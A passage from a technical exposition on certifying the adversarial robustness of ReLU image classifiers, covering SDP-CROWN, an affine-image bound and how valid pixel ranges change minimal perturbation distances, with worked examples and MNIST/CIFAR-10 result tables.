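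where $s_i = g_i + \lambda \hat{x}_i$ and $\phi_i = \min\{0,\; s_i,\; c_i - s_i\}$.

Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from the dual of a semidefinite program, but weak duality is enough to check it. Inside the ball, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 - \rho^2)$ is never positive, so adding it to $c^\top \text{ReLU}(x) - g^\top x$ cannot increase the value. The sum then splits into one term per coordinate, each with minimum $-\phi_i^2/(2\lambda)$ plus a constant, and adding these minima gives the formula.

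The multiplier $\lambda$ penalizes distance from the centre. The same penalty applies to all neurons, so the bound accounts for the fact that they can't all reach their limits at once.

In the example, $\hat{x} = 0$, $\rho = 1$, and every $c_i$ is $-1$. With the slope from bound propagation, $g_i = -\tfrac12$, every $\phi_i$ is $-\tfrac12$ and $\|\phi\|^2 = 25$. The constant is therefore

$$-\frac12\left(\lambda + \frac{25}{\lambda}\right).$$

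Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid bound. The constant is $-13$ with $\lambda = 1$ and $-5$ with the best choice, $\lambda = 5$. The linear part again contributes $-5$, so the total is $-10$, the true minimum. The constant shrinks from 50 to 5 in absolute value, a factor of $\sqrt{100}$. Chiu and colleagues prove that $\sqrt{n}$ is the largest possible improvement in the constant when the ball is centred at zero.

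For deeper layers, the method requires a ball that contains every input the neurons can receive. The ball is centred on the network's values at $\hat{x}$, and its radius is $\rho$ times the product of the spectral norms up to that layer. The method adds only one variable, $\lambda$, per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation needs about $n^2$ variables for a layer of $n$ neurons. The experiments used 300 gradient steps to adjust $\lambda$ and the slopes $\alpha$ together.

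SDP-CROWN remains weaker than a full semidefinite program where one is practical to solve. On a fully connected MNIST network with about 1,000 neurons, the low-rank method of Chiu and Zhang reached a verified accuracy of 53% at radius 1.0, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN, but it took 0.3 hours per image instead of 2.5 seconds. The 53% is uncertain because the 2026 follow-up paper reports that an attack limits robust accuracy on this benchmark to 50.5%. The two figures conflict unless the test conditions differed.

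### When a layer stretches directions unequally

The ball around a layer's inputs is a tight bound only if the weight matrices stretch all directions by similar amounts. A matrix generally turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. For example, the matrix with rows $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1.5, -0.5)$ turns the unit disc into an ellipse with semi-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc around that ellipse is 2.6 times too wide in the narrow direction.

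An extension in the 2025 paper replaces the ball with an axis-aligned ellipsoid and intersects it with the box. This helps when the neurons differ in scale, but it doesn't always help when their inputs are correlated.

Suppose we add an input $x_{101}$ to the 100-neuron example, along with 100 extra neurons that all receive $x_{101}$ and have no effect on the margin. The true minimum is still $-10$. But if $x_{101} = 1$, every extra neuron receives 1, so the vector of neuron inputs has Euclidean norm 10. The spectral norm is therefore 10, and the ball has radius 10 instead of 1. The SDP-CROWN constant becomes $-50$ and the total becomes $-55$, which is no better than the box bound.

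The ellipsoid does not help. The method scales all its axes by a single factor, and every neuron's input has the same range, so the ellipsoid is again a ball of radius 10. Intersecting it with the box removes nothing useful, because the corners of the box for the 100 original neurons are at distance 10 from the centre and so lie within the ball.

### Keeping the exact linear image

The affine-image version that Chiu and colleagues published in November 2026 describes the neuron inputs as $z = Wx + b$, with $x$ in the ball or ellipsoid of the previous layer, so it doesn't need to enclose the tilted ellipsoid in a simpler shape. This description is exact at the first layer. At later layers, the only error in the shape is inherited from the previous layer's set.

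Each neuron now has its own multiplier $\lambda_j$. If $x$ lies in a ball of radius $\rho$, and $\hat{z}$ is the value of $z$ at its centre, the simplest form of the bound is

$$c^\top \text{ReLU}(z) \;\ge\; g^\top z - \frac12\left(\sigma\rho^2 + \sum_j \left(\frac{\phi_j^2}{\lambda_j} - \lambda_j \hat{z}_j^2\right)\right),$$

with $\phi_j$ as before, but using $\lambda_j$ and $\hat{z}_j$. The number $\sigma$ must be at least the largest eigenvalue of

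$$M = W^\top \text{diag}(\lambda)\, W,$$

where $\text{diag}(\lambda)$ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. This ensures that $\sum_j \lambda_j (z_j - \hat{z}_j)^2$ is at most $\sigma\rho^2$.

The condition on $\sigma$ is a semidefinite constraint on a matrix the size of $M$, which has a row and a column for every input of the layer. Enforcing it exactly at every step would take too much computation. SDP-CROWN in effect sets $\sigma$ to $\|W\|^2$ times the largest multiplier. In the example with the extra neurons, this is 100 times the largest multiplier, even though only the extra neurons make $\|W\|$ large.

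The 2026 method uses a bound from the rows of $M$ instead. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never above the largest row sum, where off-diagonal entries count with their absolute values. This stays true if positive weights $l_i$ rescale the rows and columns, so one can take

$$\sigma = \max_i \left( M_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{l_j}{l_i} |M_{ij}| \right).$$

This condition is called scaled diagonal dominance. For the matrix with rows $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$, the largest eigenvalue is 5. The formula gives 6 with equal weights and exactly 5 with $l = (2, 1)$. The method optimises the weights along with the multipliers. If $M$ has negative entries, even the best weights can leave $\sigma$ too large, because the formula uses only absolute values.

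In the example with the extra neurons, one can set $\lambda_j = 5$ for the original neurons and $0$ for the extra ones, which have $\phi_j = 0$. $M$ is then diagonal with no entry above 5, so $\sigma = 5$. The constant is again $-5$, and the bound is $-10$, which is the true minimum.

Convolutional layers suit this approach because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image. Two inputs interact in $M$ only if some patch contains both. With a 4 by 4 patch, each input interacts with positions in at most a 7 by 7 window, so the program doesn't need to store the full matrix.

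### Optimising the slopes

The other change is to the slopes $g$. The 2025 theorem holds for any slopes, but SDP-CROWN normally takes them from α-CROWN, which chooses them to suit the box. For the upper line, α-CROWN always uses the slope $u/(u - \ell)$.

This can be a poor choice when the centre is not zero. Suppose the centre in the 100-neuron example is instead $x_i = -0.1$ for every $i$. The sum then increases most when only 25 of the coordinates move, by 0.2 each, so the true minimum is $-2.5$. The upper line has slope 0.45, and the three ways of bounding the minimum give the following results.

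| Method | Slope of the upper line | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation with the box | 0.45 | $-49.5$ |
| SDP-CROWN with the slope from the box | 0.45 | $-9$ |
| SDP-CROWN formula with the best slope | 0 | $-2.5$ |

A horizontal line is the best choice for the ball and makes the bound exact, but for the box it gives a poor bound of $-90$. Because the best line depends on the input set, the affine-image method treats $g$ as a free variable and optimises it together with the multipliers.

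### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Verifiers can tighten any of these bounds with branch-and-bound, which picks a neuron that could be on or off and computes a separate bound for each case. It keeps splitting the unproved cases until it proves them all, finds an adversarial example or runs out of time.

The next table shows verified accuracies from the 2026 paper, with mean times per image in brackets. Branch-and-bound had a time limit of 150 seconds per problem. The ceiling is the share of images on which an attack failed. Only the top three networks were trained to have small spectral norms.

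| Network | Radius | Ceiling | Product of norms | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image, branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.0 | 50.5% | 29% | 1.5% | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 49.5% (8.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 33% | 0% | 49.5% (9.0 s) | 52.5% (6.7 s) | 58% (11.0 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 63.5% (38.5 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14.3 s) |
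| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 0% | 3% | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) | 86.5% (26.7 s) |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5% | 0% | 5% | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) | 61.5% (40.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 49% (49.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 0% | 0.5% | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (20.9 s) | 42% (43.0 s) |

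The gap between the two groups comes largely from the spectral norms. Their product is between 1 and about 5 for the three networks at the top, but between 325 and 1,132 for the others. With a product of 1,000, a margin of 10 gives a certificate of about 0.01, so the product of norms cannot certify any input at the radii tested. Large norms also weaken SDP-CROWN, which uses them to build its balls or ellipsoids.

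On the networks with small norms, the affine-image method raised verified accuracy over SDP-CROWN by 2 to 11.5 percentage points. It used the same balls as SDP-CROWN on these networks because they were already nearly tight, so the gain probably comes mostly from the free slopes. On the other networks, the gain was 17 to 57.5 points. Chiu and colleagues applied the exact linear image only at the first layer of those networks, so a large part of the loss must arise at that layer.

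Branch-and-bound does not make up for a loose starting bound. BICCOS, a verifier that adds branch-and-bound and extra constraints to bounds of the α-CROWN type, proved robustness for 6% of images on ConvLarge and 13.5% on CNN-A-Adv. On ConvLarge it averaged 140 seconds per image, close to the time limit. The affine-image method proved a higher percentage on both networks in less time, without splitting.

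Small spectral norms make proofs easier but tend to lower accuracy. CNN-A-Adv classifies 70.5% of the images correctly, while a network with the same layers and small norms classifies 62% correctly. With branch-and-bound, the verified accuracy was 49% for CNN-A-Adv at radius 32/255 and 54% for the small-norm network at radius 24/255. These two figures are not directly comparable because the radii differ.

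On CNN-A-Adv, 14.5% of the images still have neither a proof of robustness nor a known adversarial example. The affine-image method supports only ReLU networks, whereas CROWN also handles other activation functions.

### From a margin bound to a distance

The binary search over radii turns any of these margin bounds into a distance by finding the radius at which the bound falls to zero.

Suppose the margin in the 100-neuron example is $5 - \sum_i \text{ReLU}(x_i)$, with the centre at zero. At radius $\rho$, bound propagation with the box gives a lower bound of $5 - 55\rho$ on the margin, which reaches zero at about $\rho = 0.09$. SDP-CROWN gives $5 - 10\rho$, which reaches zero at $\rho = 0.5$, the true distance. For a real image, the certificate is the smallest radius at which the bound reaches zero for any rival class.

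Chiu and colleagues plot such curves averaged over 20 images and nine rival classes, and read the zero crossing as the average certified radius. The zero crossing of an averaged curve can differ from the average radius. For example, if the bounds for two problems are $1 - \rho$ and $3 - 30\rho$, they cross zero at 1 and 0.1, which average 0.55, but the average of the two curves crosses zero at about 0.13. The crossings of averaged curves are useful for comparing methods, but they don't certify any particular image.

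### How large these networks are

ConvLarge, the largest network in these tests, has about 65,000 neurons and 2.5 million parameters, and takes photographs of 32 by 32 pixels as input. Moonshot AI's language model *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters, over a million times as many. Bound propagation alone can run on networks with millions of neurons, but its bounds for Euclidean balls were already almost useless on ConvLarge.

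## How does ignoring the range of valid inputs change the distance?

If pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), every valid image with $n$ pixel values lies in the box $[0,1]^n$. Many certificates ignore the box and bound the distance to the nearest point that changes the decision, whether or not that point is a valid image.

The free distance is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision when the perturbed input may take any value. The constrained distance also requires the perturbed input to be valid. Both are minima of the original problem, before any relaxation.

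### Why leaving out the range is safe

Ignoring the range of valid inputs never increases the distance, because the minimum is taken over a larger set of perturbations. A lower bound on the unconstrained distance is therefore also a lower bound on the constrained distance, so a certificate computed without the range still holds for all valid inputs, though it may be needlessly small.

If an attack finds a point outside the range of valid inputs, the length of its perturbation is an upper bound on the distance without the range constraint, but not on the distance with it. A certificate computed with the constraint can therefore be larger than that length without contradiction.

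An example with two inputs shows the effect. Let $\hat{x} = (0.9, 0.2)$, let valid inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let the decision change where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.7$. The sum at $\hat{x}$ is 1.1, so it has to rise by 0.6. The shortest way is to raise both inputs by 0.3, which gives $(1.2, 0.5)$ and a free distance of $0.3\sqrt2 \approx 0.424$. But 1.2 is outside the valid range, and the nearest valid point where the decision changes is $(1, 0.7)$. Its distance is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.510$, which is about 20% farther.

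If the decision changes at a coordinate sum of 2.1 instead of 1.7, no valid input changes it, because each coordinate is at most 1. The constrained distance is then infinite, while the free distance is 0.707, reached at $(1.4, 0.7)$.

For neural networks, the difference can arise even when the margin is constant over the valid range. Suppose the single input lies between 0 and 1, and the margin is $1 - 10\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$. Every valid input has a margin of 1. From $\hat{x} = 0.9$, the free distance is 0.2, because the margin reaches zero at 1.1. Networks are usually trained only on valid inputs, so little constrains their behaviour outside the box, and the free distance can depend on that behaviour.

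### How much the range adds for a linear classifier

Let the margin be $m(x) = w^\top x + b$, with $m(\hat{x}) = m_0 > 0$ at a valid input $\hat{x}$. To lower the margin, coordinate $i$ has to decrease if $w_i > 0$ and increase if $w_i < 0$. It cannot move in that direction if it is already at the limit, which happens when $\hat{x}_i = 0$ and $w_i > 0$, or $\hat{x}_i = 1$ and $w_i < 0$. Let $S$ be the set of coordinates that can move, and let $w_S$ contain only their weights.

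A blocked input can move only in the direction that raises the margin. For any valid perturbation $r$, the margin therefore falls by at most

$$-w_S^\top r_S \;\le\; \|w_S\|\,\|r\|,$$

and the constrained distance is at least $m_0 / \|w_S\|$. It equals this value if the inputs in $S$ can make the required moves without reaching a limit. The free distance is $m_0/\|w\|$, so the ratio of the constrained distance to the free one is

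$$\frac{\|w\|}{\|w_S\|}.$$

If the example starts from $(1, 0.2)$, the first input is already at its maximum, so only the second can increase. The sum has to rise by 0.5, which gives a distance of 0.354 if the valid range is ignored and 0.5 if it is enforced. The ratio is $\sqrt2$ because half of the squared weight is on the blocked input.

When inputs in $S$ reach the limit of their valid range, the ratio is larger than the formula gives. At $(0.9, 0.2)$ neither input is blocked, so the formula gives 1, but the true ratio is 1.20 because the first input can rise by only 0.1. This matters less for images, where a perturbation can spread over many pixels. A perturbation of length 1.5, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, changes each pixel by 0.054, so the effect comes mainly from pixels that are exactly black or white.

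In a black-and-white image, every pixel is at a limit and can move in only one direction. If the signs of the weights were independent of the pixel values, about half of the squared weight would be blocked, and the constrained distance would be about 1.41 times the free one. In a trained classifier, the weights depend on the images, which can reduce the effect. For example, if a nearest-prototype classifier has one black-and-white prototype per class and $\hat{x}$ is one of them, the nearest point on the boundary with a rival class is halfway to the rival's prototype. That point is a valid image with some grey pixels, so the range does not change the distance.

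### Finding the nearest valid point on a hyperplane

With limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ on each input, the constrained distance for a linear classifier comes from the convex program

$$\min_z \; \tfrac12\|z - \hat{x}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top z + b = 0, \quad l_i \le z_i \le u_i.$$

There is no closed formula, but the Lagrangian reduces the problem to a search for one number. Give the equality a multiplier $t$ and keep the limits as they are. The Lagrangian then splits into a separate parabola for each input, with its lowest point at $\hat{x}_i - t w_i$. If that point is outside the limits, the best allowed value is the nearest limit. The minimiser is therefore

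$$z_i(t) = \text{clip}(\hat{x}_i - t w_i),$$

where clipping replaces a value below $l_i$ with $l_i$ and a value above $u_i$ with $u_i$.

As $t$ grows from zero, each input moves only in the direction that lowers the margin, so the margin at $z(t)$ never rises. When the margin reaches zero, the multiplier term is also zero, so by weak duality $z(t)$ is the nearest valid point with zero margin.

The search can be exact. Each input with a nonzero weight reaches its limit at one value of $t$, and the margin is linear in $t$ between these values. An algorithm can sort the values, check the margin at each in order until its sign changes, and solve one linear equation. Croce and Hein note that the running time grows in proportion to $n \log n$, as it does for sorting $n$ numbers.

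In the two-input example, the search goes as follows for the thresholds 1.7 and 2.1.

| $t$ | $z(t)$ | Margin, threshold 1.7 | Margin, threshold 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.7) | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | (1, 1) | −0.3 | 0.1 |

With threshold 1.7, the margin reaches zero at $t = 0.5$, which gives the point $(1, 0.7)$ again. With threshold 2.1, both inputs reach their limits at $t = 0.8$, where the margin is 0.1. The margin stays at 0.1 for all larger $t$, which proves that no valid input reaches the hyperplane.

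### How attacks and bounds use the projection

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack of Croce and Hein performs this projection twice in every step. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point and picks the rival class whose approximate boundary, a hyperplane, is nearest. It then projects both the current point and the original input $\hat{x}$ onto that hyperplane within the box, and takes a weighted average of the results. The average stays in the box and on the hyperplane because both sets are convex, and the weight on the projection of $\hat{x}$ keeps the search close to the original input. Whenever the attack finds a point with a different label, it moves a tenth of the way back towards $\hat{x}$ and continues from there. If no valid point lies on the hyperplane, it uses the corner of the box with the smallest margin. For all but shallow networks, the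 projections take much less time than running the network.

DeepFool, an earlier attack that also uses linear approximations, ignores the limits when it projects onto the hyperplane and clips afterwards. In the example, it moves to $(1.2, 0.5)$ and clips to $(1, 0.5)$, where the sum is 1.5 and the decision has not changed. The next steps reach $(1, 0.6)$ and $(1, 0.65)$, approaching $(1, 0.7)$. Repeated clipping therefore approaches the right point for a linear classifier. For a network, the hyperplane changes at each step, and nothing in DeepFool moves the point back towards $\hat{x}$.

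The projection also improves lower bounds. The linear-region method of Croce and colleagues needs the distance from $\hat{x}$ to the nearest of many hyperplanes, one for each hidden neuron. To avoid solving a projection for every hyperplane, they first use a formula to compute the free distances, which ignore the input limits, and sort them. They then compute the constrained distances in that order and stop when the smallest one so far is below the next free distance. Suppose the three smallest free distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the constrained distances for the two nearest hyperplanes are 0.45 and 0.35. The search can stop there, because every remaining hyperplane is at least 0.5 away even without the limits.

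Including the range can also turn a lower bound into an exact distance, if it increases the distance to the edge of the linear region enough that the decision boundary becomes nearer than the edge. If the boundary is 0.6 away and the edge 0.5 away without the range, the method proves only that the distance is at least 0.5. If including the range raises these distances to 0.7 and 0.8, the constrained distance is exactly 0.7.

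### What the gap between a certificate and an attack contains

When a certificate does not use the range but the attack returns a valid input, the quantities are ordered as follows:

$$\text{relaxed bound} \;\le\; \text{free distance} \;\le\; \text{constrained distance} \;\le\; \text{length of the attack}.$$

An experimenter usually sees only the lower bound from the relaxation and the upper bound from an attack. Part of the gap between them may come from ignoring the range of valid inputs, rather than from the looseness of the relaxation or the attack's failure to find the smallest perturbation.

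Suppose that in the two-input example a relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.40 and an attack finds a valid perturbation of length 0.52. The relaxation accounts for 0.024 of the 0.12 gap and the attack for 0.010. The remaining 0.086 is the difference between the true distance without the range constraint, 0.424, and with it, 0.510. A perfect relaxation of the problem without the constraint would raise the bound only to 0.424, leaving most of the gap.

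Using the same set of inputs for the attack and the certificate makes their bounds comparable. An attack that may leave the box gives an upper bound on the unconstrained distance, so its gap to the relaxed bound comes only from the looseness of the relaxation and the excess length of the attack. Including the range in the certificate is more useful in practice if only valid inputs can occur, because the constrained distance is then the relevant one.

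For the MNIST prototypes that Voráček and Hein trained, the closed-form bound averaged 1.86 without the input range and 1.96 with it, while the exact constrained distance was 1.99. Ignoring the range therefore accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.13 difference, and the inequalities that the closed-form bound omits account for the other 0.03.

### Which published methods include the range

Zhang defines the minimal distance over all real-valued inputs, as do Kuvshinov and Günnemann, although they all test their relaxations on images with a limited pixel range. Zhang's program does not keep the mean input of the relaxed solution between 0 and 1, so that input may not be a valid image even when it changes the network's decision. Kuvshinov and Günnemann did not compare QPRel with attacks, so the mix-up in the previous example does not affect their results.

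Some works mention the range of valid inputs but don't enforce it. In *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) note that images have values between 0 and 1, but the only constraint in their program for the smallest perturbation is the linearised condition that the decision changes. They point out that a related program of theirs accepts further convex constraints.

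Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Generation of Low Distortion Adversarial Attacks via Convex Programming*, describe an attack that keeps the image within the valid range. They fix each ReLU as on or off according to the current point and solve the resulting convex program with the limits $0 \le x \le 1$. They then update the on-off pattern and repeat until it stops changing. The solution then satisfies all the constraints of the original problem, so it is a real adversarial image, and the length of its perturbation is an upper bound on the constrained distance. On a CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers, the perturbations for the easiest rival class averaged 0.154, compared with 0.158 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

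The table lists the main formulations for the minimal distance, and one for the fixed-radius problem.

| Work | What it computes | Range included |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Semidefinite relaxation | No |
| Kuvshinov and Günnemann | Quadratic relaxation | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Exact distance for nearest-neighbour classifiers | No |
| Balda and colleagues | Distance for a linear approximation | No |
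| Voráček and Hein | Exact distance for nearest-prototype classifiers | Yes |
| Croce and colleagues | Linear-region bound | Yes |
| Chiu and Zhang | Semidefinite relaxation at a fixed radius | Yes |
| Croce and Hein | FAB attack | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Convex-programming attack | Yes |

Both attacks in the table restrict inputs to the valid range, but only some of the methods that compute bounds or exact distances do. Comparing a bound from the top of the table with an attack from the bottom would therefore have the problem described above.

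### Measured differences

Croce and colleagues report that including the box raised their lower bounds by 20% on average. For a linear classifier, a ratio of 1.2 would mean that about 31% of the squared weight is blocked. For the MNIST prototypes of Voráček and Hein, the increase from 1.86 to 1.96 is only 5%, which would correspond to about 10% of the squared weight being blocked. When Voráček and Hein replaced Euclidean distance with the largest difference in any one pixel, for both the classifier and the perturbation, the average bound rose less than 2%, from 0.356 to 0.362.

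These figures compare lower bounds. None of the works discussed here reports both the exact free distance and the exact constrained distance for the same classifier and images, so they don't give the true ratio for trained networks.

An experiment on fixed-radius attacks suggests that the effect can be small. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) asked why networks trained on adversarial examples become more robust when the images are closer to pure black and white. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 moves an image to a corner of the box of valid inputs. Pushing CIFAR-10 images towards the corners reduces the volume of valid perturbations by a factor of about $2^{2990}$, which could explain the extra robustness. Ding and colleagues tested this by letting the attack leave the box, so that the volume was the same for all versions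 of the data. If the smaller volume explained the robustness, robust accuracy should have changed noticeably, but they did not observe the expected difference.

This result does not transfer directly to the minimal Euclidean distance, because Ding and colleagues limited the largest change to any pixel and measured accuracy under an attack, which may miss adversarial examples. But a linear classifier would be more sensitive to the range of valid inputs under this limit than under a Euclidean one. If the range blocks half of the total absolute weight, the distance under their measure doubles, whereas blocking half of the squared weight increases the Euclidean distance by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The lack of a visible difference is therefore some evidence that the blocked directions matter less for adversarially trained networks than the linear formula with random signs would suggest.

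### When there is no natural range

The range is not always known. Kuvshinov and Günnemann also tested QPRel on two small data sets, one of iris measurements and one of wine measurements, with each feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With such scaling, 1 normally stands for the largest value in the data set, so a larger flower would have a scaled value above 1. A certificate that assumed the range would not cover that flower. Leaving out the range is always safe because the certificate then also covers values outside it.

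Latent variables, the numbers in a network's learned internal representation, often have no limits. If a linear layer produces them, they can take any real value in principle, so the free distance is the natural quantity to bound.

In other representations, the valid inputs can form part of a sphere, as in Voráček and Hein's CIFAR-10 classifier, where each group of features is nonnegative and has a fixed length. Suppose a group has two features and a length of 1, the original vector is $(1, 0)$, and the decision changes where the second feature is at least as large as the first. If we ignore the length limit, the nearest vector that changes the decision is $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a distance of 0.707, but that vector is too short to be valid. The nearest valid one is $(0.707, 0.707)$, at a distance of 0.765. Including these limits greatly improved the verified accuracy in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

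### Rounding to 256 levels

Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so after scaling, the valid images form a grid with steps of $1/255$ within the box. The box is the smallest convex set that contains this grid, so using the box is itself a convex relaxation. The distance to the nearest grid point that changes the decision is at least the constrained distance, so any lower bound on the constrained distance also holds for it.

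Attacks usually search the box and round the result to valid pixel values. Zhang and colleagues do this in their convex-programming attack and cite earlier evidence that rounding rarely affects an attack's success. Rounding changes each pixel value by at most half a step, so it moves an MNIST image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.055 and a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, by at most 0.11.

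Rounding matters for very small perturbations. The median perturbation that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 had a length of 0.10. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each value by 0.46 steps, and rounding would restore the original image exactly. Real perturbations concentrate on some pixels, so part of the change survives, but an attack at this scale has to check the label again after rounding.

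## What do limits on valid inputs add to the relaxation itself?

Limiting inputs to their valid range can increase the true distance, and it can tighten a relaxation even when the true distance stays the same. A relaxed program allows combinations of inputs and neuron values that no real input produces, and the limits rule out some of them. How many they rule out depends on how the program encodes the limits.

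### Two forms of the same range

For an input $x$ with limits $l$ and $u$, two conditions are equivalent:

$$l \le x \le u \qquad \text{and} \qquad (x - l)(x - u) \le 0.$$

The original problem is the same with either condition. Dathathri and colleagues, for example, state the fixed-radius problem with linear limits on the inputs and quadratic conditions for the ReLUs. A relaxation, however, depends on which condition is used.

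The linear form adds almost no computation to a QP, because the variables and objective stay the same. But adding a constraint that the solution already satisfies does not change a convex program's optimal value. In the one-neuron example with $\hat{x} = -3$, the relaxed input moves only to $-1$. If valid inputs range from $-3$ to 1, the linear limits leave the certificate at 3.46 because $-1$ is valid. The true distance is still 4, because the nearest boundary point, $x = 1$, is valid too.

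In an SDP, the linear form limits only the mean of the relaxed input. In the earlier example, two ReLUs receive $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, with both inputs between $-1$ and 1. With only the linear limits, the variance of the inputs can grow without bound, and so can the relaxed outputs. The upper bound of 2.41 on the sum of the outputs comes from the quadratic form.

Raghunathan and colleagues use the quadratic form to limit the variance of each variable. In the vector picture, it keeps the input's vector inside a sphere with centre at height $\tfrac12(l + u)$ and radius $\tfrac12(u - l)$. The vector has no horizontal part at the top or bottom of the sphere, so an input whose mean equals one of its limits has no variance.

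### One neuron with a limited input

Let the valid range in the one-neuron example be $[-a, 1]$. The original input $\hat{x} = -a$ is at the lower end, the nearest boundary point is at the upper end, and the true distance is still $1 + a$. Adding the quadratic form to QPRel with a multiplier $\mu \ge 0$ gives

$$\min_{x, z} \; (x + a)^2 + \lambda z(z - x) + \mu (x + a)(x - 1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge x, \quad z \ge 1.$$

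The new term is never positive for a valid input, so the optimal value is still a lower bound on the squared distance. The term also adds curvature in $x$. The determinant of the Hessian is now $4\lambda(1 + \mu) - \lambda^2$, so the objective is convex for

$$\lambda \le 4(1 + \mu).$$

The multiplier for the ReLU could not exceed 4 before. For $a = 3$ and the largest allowed $\lambda$, the optimal value is $16 - 4/(1 + \mu)$, which approaches the true squared distance of 16 as $\mu$ grows.

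| $\mu$ | Largest $\lambda$ | Certificate at $a = 3$ (true distance 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 8 | 3.74 |
| 3 | 16 | 3.87 |
| 15 | 64 | 3.97 |

Too large a $\mu$ can weaken the certificate, because the new term is negative inside the range and lowers the objective there. For $a = 9$, the best choice is $\mu = \tfrac23$, which raises the certificate from 6 to 6.32. With $\mu = 3$ it falls to 5.27, below the 6 obtained without the range.

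The SDP finds the best multipliers itself, and its random-variable interpretation explains these numbers. Let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the relaxed input. The relaxed neuron can return 1 only if $v \ge 4(1 - m)$, and the quadratic form of the range requires $v \le (1 - m)(m + a)$. If $m < 1$, both can hold only when

$$m \ge 4 - a,$$

which means that the mean input has to move by at least 4. For $a \le 3$, such a move would take it to 1 or beyond, so the only solution is $m = 1$ with no variance, and the relaxation is exact. Without the range, it was exact only up to $a = 1$. For $a = 9$, the mean moves from $-9$ to $-5$ and the variance is 24, so the optimal value is $16 + 24 = 40$.

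For $a \ge 3$, the certificate is $2\sqrt{1 + a}$ with the input range and $2\sqrt{a}$ without it, so the gain becomes negligible far from the boundary.

| $a$ | True distance | Without the range | With the quadratic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.83 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.46 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 6 | 6.32 |
| 99 | 100 | 19.90 | 20 |

The gain also depends on where $\hat{x}$ lies within the range. For $a = 9$, the certificate is 6.08 if the range extends 1 below $\hat{x}$, but if it extends 2 below, the certificate is 6, the same as without the range.

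Linear limits can still help indirectly. In this example the neuron's input is $x$ itself, so the range also gives pre-activation bounds of $-a$ and 1. The upper edge of the resulting triangle runs from $(-a, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so an output of 1 forces $x = 1$, and the bound becomes exact for every $a$. In an image classifier, however, a neuron takes a weighted sum of many pixels, and the range alone limits its input only loosely. If a neuron has 784 weights of size 0.1, half of them positive, pixels between 0 and 1 allow its input to vary between about $-39$ and 39, apart from the bias, while a Euclidean ball of radius 1 allows a change of at most 2.8.

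### The cost with many inputs

With more than one input, each pixel needs its own multiplier $\mu_i$, so an MNIST image has 784 and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Using one shared value loses much of the benefit, because the multiplier of a pixel that influences no neuron only lowers the bound. It lowers the squared bound by $\mu^2/(4(1 + \mu))$ for a black or white pixel and by $\mu/4$ for a pixel at 0.5. With $\mu = 0.1$ and 784 such pixels, the total loss is 1.8 if all are black and 19.6 if all are mid-grey. Kuvshinov and Günnemann obtained squared certificates of about 3 on their robust MNIST networks, so either loss would be serious.

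The best multipliers also depend on the image and the rival class, so a single multiplier search for all images would no longer be enough for QPRel. For the SDP, the range adds one linear inequality per pixel but does not enlarge the matrix, which already contains the squares of the inputs.

In the fixed-radius SDP, the Euclidean ball is already a quadratic constraint, and it limits the total variance of all pixels to $\rho^2$. The range also limits the variance of each pixel to at most $m(1 - m)$, where $m$ is the pixel's mean, so a black pixel can have variance only if its mean rises above zero.

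Raghunathan and colleagues used quadratic input limits for perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. Their formulation sets the limits at $\hat{x}_i \pm 0.1$ and does not cut them off at 0 and 1. For a black pixel, cutting them off would replace the interval $[-0.1, 0.1]$ with $[0, 0.1]$ and reduce the largest variance the pixel can have from 0.01 to 0.0025. The limits for the hidden layers would also tighten, because they are computed from the input intervals by interval arithmetic. Raghunathan and colleagues did not measure the effect of the pixel range in their experiments.

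### Minimising over a ball and a box

Bound propagation ends by minimising a linear function $g^\top x + h$ over the allowed inputs. Over a ball of radius $\rho$, the minimum is $g^\top \hat{x} + h - \rho\|g\|$. To include the range, a verifier has to solve

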